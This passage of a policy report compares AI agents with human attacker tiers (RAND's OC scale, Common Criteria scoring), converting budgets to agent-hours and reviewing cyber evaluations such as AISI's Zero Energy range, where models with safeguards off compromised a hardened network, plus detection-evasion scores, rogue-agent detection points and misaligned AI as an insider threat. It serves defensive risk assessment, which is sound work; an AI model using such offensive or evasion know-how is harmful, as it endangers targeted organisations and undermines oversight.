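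The resource list has a different weakness, which is that its values describe kinds of human organization and don't specify amounts or access. A hobbyist outside a company and a system administrator inside it can get the same pair of values, although analysts can mark a disgruntled or careless insider using a separate list of actor types. Analysts may also add their own values, so they could describe an AI agent more exactly. They could use STIX's "accidental" motivation to record harm that a system did not intend.

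### Points for an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of technology products. Its evaluators estimate how much effort a particular attack on a particular product requires, called attack potential, rather than grading a person or group. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) assigns points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how much access the attack needs) and equipment. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything more is Beyond High.

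The example below applies the official points to three invented attacks on the same product. An outside expert works for three weeks with a confidential design document and specialised equipment. A novice spends almost six months with free tools. An employee with some skill knows a secret that the developer shares with only a few people.

| Factor | Outside expert | Patient novice | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
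| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 18 (Moderate) | 18 (Moderate) | 18 (Moderate) |

If any of these attacks works, the product cannot claim to resist attackers of Moderate potential. It can still claim Enhanced-Basic if no easier attack succeeds.

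So very different attackers can get the same grade. This is by design, because time, skill and equipment can partly replace one another. It makes sense for a certificate, since the product is equally broken whoever breaks it. A company choosing its defences also needs to know how the attackers differ. Stricter control of secrets might stop the employee but would do nothing about the novice, who uses only public information.

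The separate entries also show how much each attack depends on time. If an AI agent did the novice's six months of work in a day and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 18 to 1. The same speed-up would reduce the expert's total only to 14, which is still Moderate. A grader who had kept only the "Moderate" rating could not have predicted this difference.

If the window of opportunity is too short for an attack, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting, regardless of its points on the other factors. The manual's example is an attack that takes two weeks against a key that changes every week.

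Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its scoring table has no points for motivation. The manual explains that it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation, except at the extremes. It also states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. In its worked example, a layman guesses a four-digit code in about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack 1 point and rates it below Basic, but its tables give a total of 2 and start Basic at 0.

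Specialists have adapted the table. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats the number of sample devices an attacker needs as a separate factor, whereas the general table includes it in the window of opportunity. The version for smartcards gives separate points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compare the two tables and point out that connected devices pose a different problem from smartcards because an attack that spreads from one device to many is catastrophic, and that existing ratings hardly consider attacks with several parts.

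That last gap would matter for an AI agent, which may combine several small weaknesses and then repeat the attack on other machines with little extra effort. Common Criteria does warn that a product's flaws can be easier to exploit together than their individual ratings suggest, but it leaves the adjustment to the evaluator.

### Points for observed behaviour

Anthropic also adds up points, but it scores what people have done with its models. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for "threat", which includes intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 are for "vulnerability", meaning how far the model can enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Up to 30 are for actual or potential impact.

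Many risk formulas multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they also want to notice incomplete cases. A novice with no hostile intent might accidentally produce a self-spreading attack, or a determined criminal might build working malware but not yet have used it on anyone. Multiplying would give both cases a score of zero. They acknowledge that, as a result of adding, their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

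Adding the points also makes these two people hard to tell apart. Suppose the novice gets 5 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, while the criminal gets 30, 30 and 0. Both score 60, though one may need a warning and the other an investigation.

The results weaken the case for grading attackers by skill. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of attack techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the software it had built around the model, which let the AI carry out whole stages of an attack on its own.

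These correlations deserve some caution because they compare parts of Anthropic's own rating with one another, and Claude, the company's model, graded the technical skill. The sample also includes only accounts that had been caught and had left enough evidence to analyse. The study is stronger evidence that technical skill and the number of techniques are poor substitutes for Anthropic's full assessment than that they fail to predict damage.

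Because the score depends on observed activity, it can rise when an account moves from writing malware to working inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines in a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The two half-year figures compare different groups of accounts, so they don't track how any one user's score changed, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

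This kind of grade also can't be assigned until an attacker has acted, and it doesn't score money or staff separately. A well-funded group that has done little so far could therefore score below a careless amateur.

### What an AI grade could borrow

The most useful feature of these classifications is that the Sandia matrix and STIX rate attributes separately. Someone grading AI systems would have to drop the assumption that certain combinations of attributes cannot occur, and keep the individual ratings even when a defender also wants one overall tier. Access needs its own rating, as it has in the Sandia matrix.

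Common Criteria sets firmer boundaries than "moderate resources" because its limits on time and access are figures that two graders could check. Its entry that overrules the other scores would also suit AI systems, since an agent with no route to a target cannot make up for that with skill. The smartcard practice of scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition would help with agents that can copy a working attack with almost no effort.

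A grader could borrow the Defense Science Board's distinction between attackers who use, find and create flaws, as long as the grader no longer infers wealth from it. The Board put only states in the group that creates flaws, but a coding agent that contributes to a widely used product is already part of the product's development, and could insert a flaw with one account and hardly any money.

Observed behaviour, which Anthropic's score includes, works better as a reason to regrade a system than as part of its resource grade. An agent that starts exploring a network may have found new resources, or it may have had them all along.

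A scale for AI systems would do better not to add the resources together. In a simple sum, a large budget could offset a missing network connection, so an agent that can't reach any other system might get the same total as one with $500 and an administrator's password.

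## Converting a human attacker's resources into an AI system's

RAND's definitions specify numbers of people, days and dollars. A company that deploys an AI system can usually list the number of copies it will run, the hours they may work and the money they may spend, so most of these quantities have some counterpart at launch. Time converts almost directly, headcount depends on the budget, and legal cover hardly converts at all.

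### RAND's quantities on launch day

The closest equivalent to headcount is the number of instances, or running copies of a model, that can work at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand, which are instances given part of the job by a lead agent. Such totals can mislead because the agents may not all run at once. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a guide to a feature of Anthropic's coding tool, gives a limit of 1,000 agents per run but only 16 at once. The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation work alongside each other for years, so the comparable figure for such a run is 16.

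However, a limit per run may not limit the whole job. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that hundreds of agents working in parallel took eleven days to translate Bun, a large program, into another programming language. That job either used many runs at once or had different limits, and a grader would need to find out which.

For people, "several weeks" covers both working and waiting. An AI system's time has two measures, the length of the deployment and the hours the system runs during it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, customers of the company's hosted agents pay for runtime only while an agent is working. If an agent waited three weeks for a system administrator to go on holiday and then worked for ten minutes, the customer would pay for ten minutes of runtime. An agent can also work through nights and weekends, so it can fit three working weeks, or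 120 hours, into five days.

An AI system's budget is the money it can direct, which may be far less than its operator spends on it. A human attacker can spend the same dollar on a server, a software flaw or a bribe, whereas money set aside for running a model usually pays only for running it. A grader therefore needs to record the running budget separately from money the system can spend freely.

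Even an AI system's running budget needs checking, because the spending limit set for it may not be the one that applies. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard customer tiers, and no cap for customers with custom terms. A company can set lower limits for separate workspaces within its account, but a limit on the default workspace may not stop hosted agents there, leaving only the company-wide limit. If the workspace limit were $500, a grader who relied on it could record a budget of $500 for an agent able to spend many times that.

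For an AI system, infrastructure means the servers, accounts and software that the operator connects at launch, plus the computing power that runs the model, which a human attacker doesn't need. A hacker who loses a server can still think, but an agent that uses a commercial model stops when the provider closes the account. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most capable agents depend on a few such providers, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent. An agent with its own copy of the weights and hardware to run them doesn't have this weakness, so the grade should include who controls that hardware.

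Prior access is easy to convert because the operator can list the system's accounts and what each one gives access to. But access is always to a particular target. A coding agent that can change its own company's software has a great deal of access to that company and none to an unrelated bank, while its other entries are the same for both targets. AI systems often have far more access than their other resources would suggest, so this entry is especially important.

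Legal cover, which lets a state's employees break foreign laws with little fear of arrest, has no good counterpart for an AI system. Nobody can arrest a program, but providers can close its accounts and prosecutors can pursue its operators. Interception of communications has a counterpart if, for example, a telephone company connects an agent to its network, and the grader can record that as access. For ordinary commercial deployments, the entry for state resources is "none".

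### The tiers in person-days

The calculations need numbers in place of phrases such as "several weeks". The table below assumes five working days at OC1, three working weeks at OC2, four months of 21 working days each at OC3, one year of 250 working days at OC4, and three such years at OC5.

| Category | People × days | Person-days | Increase on the category below | Budget per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
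| OC1 | 1 × 5 | 5 | – | $200 |
| OC2 | 1 × 15 | 15 | 3 times | $667 |
| OC3 | 10 × 84 | 840 | 56 times | $1,190 |
| OC4 | 100 × 250 | 25,000 | 30 times | $400 |
| OC5 | 1,000 × 750 | 750,000 | 30 times | $1,333 |

The steps between tiers are very uneven. An OC2 operation has only ten more person-days of labour than an OC1 operation, but an OC3 operation has 56 times as much as an OC2 operation. An operation of 100 person-days falls between the two, with almost seven times the labour of OC2 and about an eighth of that of OC3.

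Different assumptions would change the numbers but still leave large gaps between the tiers. If "several months" meant six instead of four, OC3 would have 1,260 person-days, which is still 84 times as many as OC2 and about a twentieth as many as OC4.

In the last column, budget per person-day rises from OC1 to OC3, oddly falls by two thirds at OC4, and then rises again. RAND doesn't specify whether an operation's budget includes wages. This matters little for human attackers, because an amateur works unpaid and a state employs its hackers anyway. It matters more for an AI system, because someone has to pay for its work out of an operating budget.

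### Buying labour by the hour

An AI system's budget largely determines its headcount, whereas a human group's budget and headcount are separate facts. A criminal with $10,000 cannot recruit ten experienced colleagues the same day, but an agent with the same money and an account at a model provider can come close by starting more instances until the money runs out.

In a worked example from Anthropic's late-November 2026 price list, the model Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writes 15,000 during a one-hour coding session. The tokens cost $0.50 and the hosting $0.08, for a total of $0.58. The same session with the stronger Fable 5.2 would cost $1.08.

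That is a light workload for an hour, and an agent that keeps rereading long files would use many more tokens. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of an agent that searched a network for weaknesses cost $18.21 and $59 an hour. It also cites a salary of $125,034 a year for a human who does such work. At that salary, 100 people would cost $12.5 million a year. That is more than the whole OC4 budget, which suggests that the budget leaves out at least some wages.

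The next table converts each category's person-days into eight-hour days of agent work, priced at a low of $0.58 an hour and a high of $59.

| Category | Hours of work | Budget in the definition | Same hours at $0.58 | Same hours at $59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 40 | $1,000 | $23 | $2,360 |
| OC2 | 120 | $10,000 | $70 | $7,080 |
| OC3 | 6,720 | $1 million | $3,898 | $396,480 |
| OC4 | 200,000 | $10 million | $116,000 | $11.8 million |
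| OC5 | 6 million | $1 billion | $3.5 million | $354 million |

At $59 an hour, the human scale still works fairly well, because each budget buys very roughly the labour of its own category, although the OC1 and OC4 budgets buy less. At $0.58 an hour, every budget below OC5 buys more labour than the next category up has. The $10,000 of an OC2 operation buys more than twice the hours of an OC3 operation, and the $1 million of an OC3 operation buys more than eight times the hours of an OC4 operation.

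Money, headcount and time are therefore largely one resource. At the low price, $500 buys 862 agent-hours, enough to run one agent for 36 days or 36 agents for one day. Anthropic's lowest standard tier lets a customer's Opus 5.5 instances write 400,000 tokens a minute, enough for about 1,600 of these light sessions at once, though separate limits on sudden growth would slow the start. Together, 1,600 sessions would use up the $500 in 32 minutes. A grader who recorded "1,600 instances" and "36 days" for this agent would give it 1,600 times the labour it can afford. Recording agent-hours as a single entry, with a note of the maximum number of agents at once, avoids this error.

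The entry also needs a date and a model name, because prices change. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens. An agent may also find its own savings. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to build and publish an iPhone app. Partway through, it reorganized its work without being asked and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. But a grader shouldn't assume that costs only fall. Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the well-known graphs of agents completing ever longer tasks leave out what the work costs.

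An hour of agent work isn't necessarily worth an hour of human work either. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, proposes comparing the two by converting the cost of tokens, experiments and human labour into dollars, then finding the budget at which people become better value than the agent. METR calls this budget the agent's "expenditure horizon".

Its trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human contributors' work was worth an estimated $250,000 in total.

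If hacking follows the same pattern, later hours accomplish less than earlier ones, so the low hourly prices in the table exaggerate what a large budget can achieve. However, developers have since released much stronger models, which probably have longer horizons. An attacker may also need only one success, whereas the contest rewarded steady improvement. For now, agent-hours are best treated as a measure of effort, and they are a poor guide to results until someone has tested the model.

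### Where expertise goes

Stix and colleagues separate "intrinsic" factors, such as capabilities, from "extrinsic" ones, such as affordances and permissions. The OC definitions include skill, an intrinsic factor that a list of starting affordances leaves out.

The same model can therefore have several grades. Fable 5.2 has almost no resources in a chat window, but considerable resources when it has a server and a bank account. Bollinger and colleagues similarly argue that a model managing supplies for a defence ministry poses different risks from an identical one in a hospital supply chain.

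Models with similar resource grades can also achieve different results, as METR's trial shows. All six models began with the same version of the training code and the same spending limit, so their starting grades would have been about the same. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out, after checking, to be random noise, while Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%.

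Extra money doesn't reliably make up for missing skill. In a separate post on measuring ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches on a fixed budget from the budget it needs to reach a fixed score. The needed budget is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. If a model cannot find a particular flaw, thousands of extra agent-hours may achieve nothing, while a better model might find it for a few dollars. Adding instances has a similar limit, because 100 copies of one model share most of the same knowledge and blind spots, while the 100 people in an OC4 operation include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations.

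A small budget is poor evidence that an AI system has limited skill. The developer has already paid to train the model, so a customer with $10 can rent the same expertise as a customer with $1 million, only for less time.

Skill and resources aren't fully separate. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an AI agent's capability grows with its computing power, so a larger running budget may improve the quality of its work as well as the quantity. Testers often let a model spend until its score stops improving, which shows the best it can do. A test used for grading would be more useful if it gave the model the budget it will have in deployment.

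A grader also has to record which safeguards are active, because the name "Fable 5.2" doesn't fully specify the skill available for an attack. For most applications, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic lets approved security teams apply for stronger cyber capabilities on other models.

A sensible grade has two parts, the system's resources and the model with its safeguards, for example "OC2 resources; Opus 5.5 with standard cyber safeguards". To call the system an OC2 attacker, the grader would also need evidence that the model can do what a broadly capable security professional can.

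### Three starting positions

Three hypothetical deployments show how the entries work. All use Opus 5.5 at $0.58 an hour, and the possible target is the company that runs the coding agent.

The chat assistant has no tools and answers one user's questions for an hour. Its provider may be running a million other conversations at once, but the assistant's headcount is one because copies that cannot communicate or share work don't form a team. It can affect the world only through what the user does with its answers. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced future system might manipulate a user into giving it more affordances, but a starting grade leaves out such reachable resources.

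The coding agent has $500 and an account in the company's code repository. Suppose the $500 can pay only for tokens and hosting, and the agent runs for one 12-hour night with up to 16 subagents at once. That gives it up to 192 hours of work for about $111. According to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, subagents in Anthropic's coding tool inherit the session's list of allowed tools, so all 16 have the agent's access.

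The last agent has $5,000 to spend however it likes and runs on a server rented for 30 days. If it spent all the money on running time, it could keep about 12 instances working continuously.

The table gives the OC category that fits each entry best.

| Entry | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Agent with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances at once | 1 | Up to 16 | About 12 |
| Running time | 1 hour | 12 hours | 30 days |
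| Labour, in eight-hour days | One eighth of a day: below OC1 | 24: OC2 | About 1,080: OC3 |
| Money to spend freely | None: below OC1 | None: below OC1 | $5,000: OC2 |
| Infrastructure | None: OC1 | A test machine: OC2 | A server and a model account: OC2 |
| Access to the company | None: OC1 to OC3 | Can change its code: OC3, as an insider | None: OC1 to OC3 |
| State resources | None: OC1 to OC3 | None: OC1 to OC3 | None: OC1 to OC3 |

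The chat assistant is easy to grade because nothing in its column requires more than OC1. It may know more about software flaws than most professionals, but it has no means of its own to use that knowledge.

The coding agent's entries vary the most. It has no money to spend freely, but it has the labour of a lone professional and the access of an employee. An average would put it at about OC2, but its access places it among the insiders in OC3.

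The agent with $5,000 has about 45 times as much labour as the coding agent but has to break in first. Its entries for labour and money both count the same $5,000, so spending $2,500 on other servers and tools would reduce its labour to about 540 days. It could not buy even the cheapest zero-day on the open market, although a skilled enough model might find one itself.

Its grade is also much more sensitive to price. At $59 an hour, $5,000 buys fewer than 11 eight-hour days, and the labour entry falls from OC3 to OC2. The coding agent's labour would also fall, to about one day, but the agent would stay in OC3 because its access doesn't depend on the price of tokens.

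## AI systems measured against human attacker tiers

Two of the hypothetical deployments reached OC3 on a single resource. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, uses the same category to describe what an AI system can accomplish. The report, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in March 2026, requires a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) to match at least an OC3 operation without human supervision. It summarizes OC3 by the people, time and money involved.

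### The OC3 threshold for autonomous agents

Ee and colleagues give two reasons for drawing the line at OC3, where the consequences of attacks become a matter of national security. First, attackers below OC3 mostly take whatever opportunities they find, while those at OC3 can keep up a campaign for months, coordinate advanced techniques at every stage and seriously damage a well-defended target, as in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline. Second, such operations become useful to governments at OC3 for espionage, attacks on critical infrastructure or gaining a foothold in an adversary's networks before a conflict.

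The threshold is based on capability. The summary of OC3 leaves out attack infrastructure and prior access. This suits the report's purpose, because a HACCA must be able to set up its own servers and find its own funds. But it also means that an agent could qualify with almost no resources at launch.

Ee and colleagues consider resources when they discuss who could run such an agent. If the first suitable models have about 10 trillion weights, only organizations capable of OC4 or OC5 operations could host one at first. If 50 to 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips were enough, a crime syndicate might be able to host one. These grades apply to the operator, and the agent may belong in a different category. For example, a state intelligence service with OC5 resources could run an agent whose work is only OC3-equivalent.

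### When such agents might arrive

Ee and colleagues estimate a date using the task horizon, the longest task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. They set the target at one month of work, or about 192 hours, and extend two trends towards it. One trend comes from METR's software tasks and the other from cyber tasks used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The last row of the table shows the same method applied to newer software results.

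| Trend | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date for 192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, from December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, from mid-2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 8 months | 7.2 | Second quarter of 2030 |
| Software, from November 2026 | About 40 hours | 3.6 months | 2.3 | Mid-2027 |

The first two rows produce the report's estimate of 2028 to 2030, and the software half already looks too late. METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The older trend would have put the horizon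 at about 20 hours by then, half the actual figure. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, the software horizon would reach one month of work in early 2028.

However, mid-2027 is not a forecast for the first HACCA. METR has added much longer tasks to its tests, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. Faisal also reports that models are still worse than people at work that requires judgment, and a campaign against an alert opponent would probably involve such work. A HACCA needs all its capabilities at once, so the first one cannot appear until the slowest capability has developed.

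The projected dates depend as much on the target as on the trend. If a campaign required a six-month horizon, the original dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032. Requiring higher reliability also delays the dates, and some steps of an attack allow only one try. GPT-5.2, the model behind the first row, had a horizon of 55 minutes when the researchers required success 80% of the time. From that starting point, the seven-month trend reaches 192 hours in mid-2030. But Ee and colleagues point out that an attacker who can retry easily needs only occasional success, so a model could become dangerous well before it meets any of these targets.

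### People and agents on the same challenges

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* puts the AI system on a scale built for people. *Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, instead gives the AI system its own row in a matrix. The other rows rank human attackers by expertise, from non-technical users to nation-states. The columns list the expertise, scale, or attack tools built by others that each attacker could gain from AI. Added expertise could let technical people who aren't security experts run an attack from start to finish, and could let a cybercrime organization succeed against hardened targets.

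The row for the AI model lists self-improvement and autonomous replication. This lets Irregular avoid deciding how many hackers a model is equivalent to. But the row has no levels, so a weak agent and a strong one share it, and it doesn't record what resources either can use. The human rows are also based on capability, because they rank attackers by expertise rather than by budget or access.

Two RAND studies are relevant to the matrix's entry for technical non-experts. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), reports a randomized trial run for AISI with 157 participants, sorted by skill. Half had access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. All attempted challenges that together formed three complete attacks.

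AI helped much less than one might expect from the matrix. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The effects across the three attacks were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Model refusals account for some of the difficulty. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of these participants had to follow up at least three times.

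RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had been given eight hours. The agents' instructions contained hardly any knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

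These studies are strong evidence that such challenges now require less technical skill, but they don't isolate the cause. The agents used newer models than the participants had, and they worked directly on the problem instead of advising a person in a chat window. Either difference could explain much of the gap. One agent also built on progress that a different model had left behind in the target system, which saved time and money, so starting fresh may cost slightly more than the reported figure.

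The user's expertise may still matter outside RAND's tests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams in hacking contests planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Experts got better results from this than novices, partly because they gave the assistant more technical detail.

Both RAND studies graded capability by the challenges the agents completed. The agents' resources, $20 and a few hours, were far below even the OC1 limits. But the results don't show what an amateur could do to a real company, because the targets were passive and nobody was watching for an attack. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders.

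### A hardened network without defenders

AISI's latest test has a much harder target, though still no active defenders. The target, Zero Energy, is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier simulations contained a weakness for the model to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that this one tested whether a model could find its own way through a network with no planted route.

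AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

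For comparison, Ee and colleagues cite an average of about 11 hours for human attackers to get from first access to an attempt on the systems that control a company's network. That average comes from real companies, most of them probably less well protected than Zero Energy, so people would likely need longer there.

The models had several advantages that an attacker would normally lack, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and an additional Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection software but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The models also started with more access than AISI intended, because a setup error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

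The test may have been harder than a real attack in other ways, because Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but twelve is a small sample. If the runs were independent, a true success rate as low as about 78% would be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. All twelve runs were attacks on the same network with the same setup error, so they don't show how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

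AISI graded capability, and OpenAI's label for these models is also based on capability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion refers to money, accounts or a starting position. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the "Critical" rating for both models.

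A less conclusive evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that this did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Irregular's scores also suggest why the missing defenders matter, since a live security team would test a model's ability to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%.

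Zero Energy also provides a rough check on the cyber half of the 2028 to 2030 estimate. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. If cyber horizons double every eight months, they should have grown about 1.8-fold by November. Compromising a hardened network with no planted route looks like a larger step than that, which suggests that 2030 is too late. The result can't be added to the trend curve to get a new date, because 15.4 hours is the time the model took, and the trend uses the time a human expert would need.

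### What the OC budgets would buy

To compare Zero Energy with RAND's budgets, the next table divides each budget by the median cost of a run and counts only complete runs. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no cost per success because its runs failed.

| Category | Budget | Runs by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 | Runs by GPT-6 Astra at $429 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 59 | 23 |
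| OC3 | $1 million | 5,952 | 2,331 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 59,523 | 23,310 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | About 5.95 million | About 2.33 million |

Even the amateur's budget pays for five attempts. Run one after another, they would take about 77 hours, which is also within the several days allowed for OC1. Running costs therefore no longer distinguish an amateur from a crime syndicate for this kind of attack.

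The larger numbers are less informative. Nobody needs 5,952 attempts on one network, and runs against thousands of different networks would have costs and success rates that AISI didn't measure. A median is also an unreliable basis for a large budget, because a few very expensive runs would raise the average without changing the median. The price covers only the use of the model, not obtaining a version without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, or getting into the position from which the runs began.

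The runs also give a better estimate of what agent work costs. GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $11 an hour, within the earlier calculated range of $0.58 to $59. It used 73.1 million tokens in the median run, or about 4.7 million an hour. That is 73 times as many as in the light coding session behind the $0.58 figure, so that figure is a poor guide to the cost of serious hacking.

At $11 an hour, the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation buys about 910 hours of work, which is more than the 120 hours of an OC2 operation and less than the 6,720 hours of an OC3 operation. The OC1, OC3 and OC4 budgets also each buy more labour than their own category has and less than the next one up. A grader who uses only an AI system's budget would therefore underestimate its labour, though by less than a full tier.

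### Output and starting position

"OC3-equivalent" describes an AI system's output but not the resources it started with. The label could apply to an agent that begins with $1 million and a network of servers, or to one that begins with a single rented machine and has to find everything else. A defender might stop the agent with one machine by blocking its first payment or closing its first account, but those measures would hardly slow the well-funded one.

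The Zero Energy setup error shows that the starting position can affect results even in a test of capability. If AISI corrected the error and repeated the runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same skills but would have to break into the outer machines first, so it could succeed less often and cost more. It is unclear how much of the original result depended on the extra access.

As of December 2026, no published scale appears to grade AI systems by their starting affordances alone. A grader can still describe the Zero Energy agent in the two-part form suggested earlier, which lists its resources separately from the model and its safeguards. The second part would be GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards off.

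The agent's resources are hard to match to a single tier on RAND's scale. Its median cost of $168 and running time of 15.4 hours are within the limits of OC1, but one machine with standard hacking tools is closer to the personal infrastructure of OC2. The agent had no account on the company's network, so it wasn't an insider, but it could reach internal services that should have been closed to outsiders. RAND's scale has no obvious place for this intermediate level of access.

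## AI systems as insiders: wide access, few other resources

The Zero Energy agent had no account on the network it attacked. An agent that works for a company usually has one, because it needs one to sort mail or fix code. On RAND's scale, attackers who start with significant access of this kind are insiders, in the same tier (OC3) as crime syndicates.

### Two kinds of attacker in one category

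RAND's OC3 definition covers both a syndicate and insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. The insiders have far fewer resources and less expertise than the syndicate, but they have significant access to the organization's sensitive resources. The definition gives no figures for an insider's money, time or skill.

Nevo and colleagues group the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. They acknowledge that the necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes everything needed against both. The grouping therefore reflects the defender's investment more than the attackers' strength.

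This fits poorly with the monotonic rule, under which each category includes the capacities of those below it. An OC2 attacker has up to $10,000, several weeks and a personal set of attack tools. A disgruntled employee with $300 and no tools ranks one category higher despite having less money and infrastructure. The employee has more access, so neither attacker has more of every resource. A single scale can rank them only if someone decides how much money an employee's access is worth.

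The rule still holds for OC3 as a whole, since the syndicate exceeds the OC2 attacker on people, time, money and infrastructure. It is harder to apply to OC4, because an OC4 operation should have everything that OC3 includes, but RAND's definition of OC4 doesn't specify any initial access. A state agency can often recruit an employee, but it gains that access during the operation.

The defences are easier to rank than the attackers. SL4 includes every SL3 measure, so a company at SL4 has also prepared for insiders. SL2 does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that graded its agent by budget and chose SL2 would have no defences designed for the agent's main advantage, its insider access.

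### The argument that AI systems are insiders

Apollo Research made the case for including AI systems in a June 2026 memorandum to the US government, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). The argument has four steps:

1. An insider is someone with authorized access to an organization's resources.
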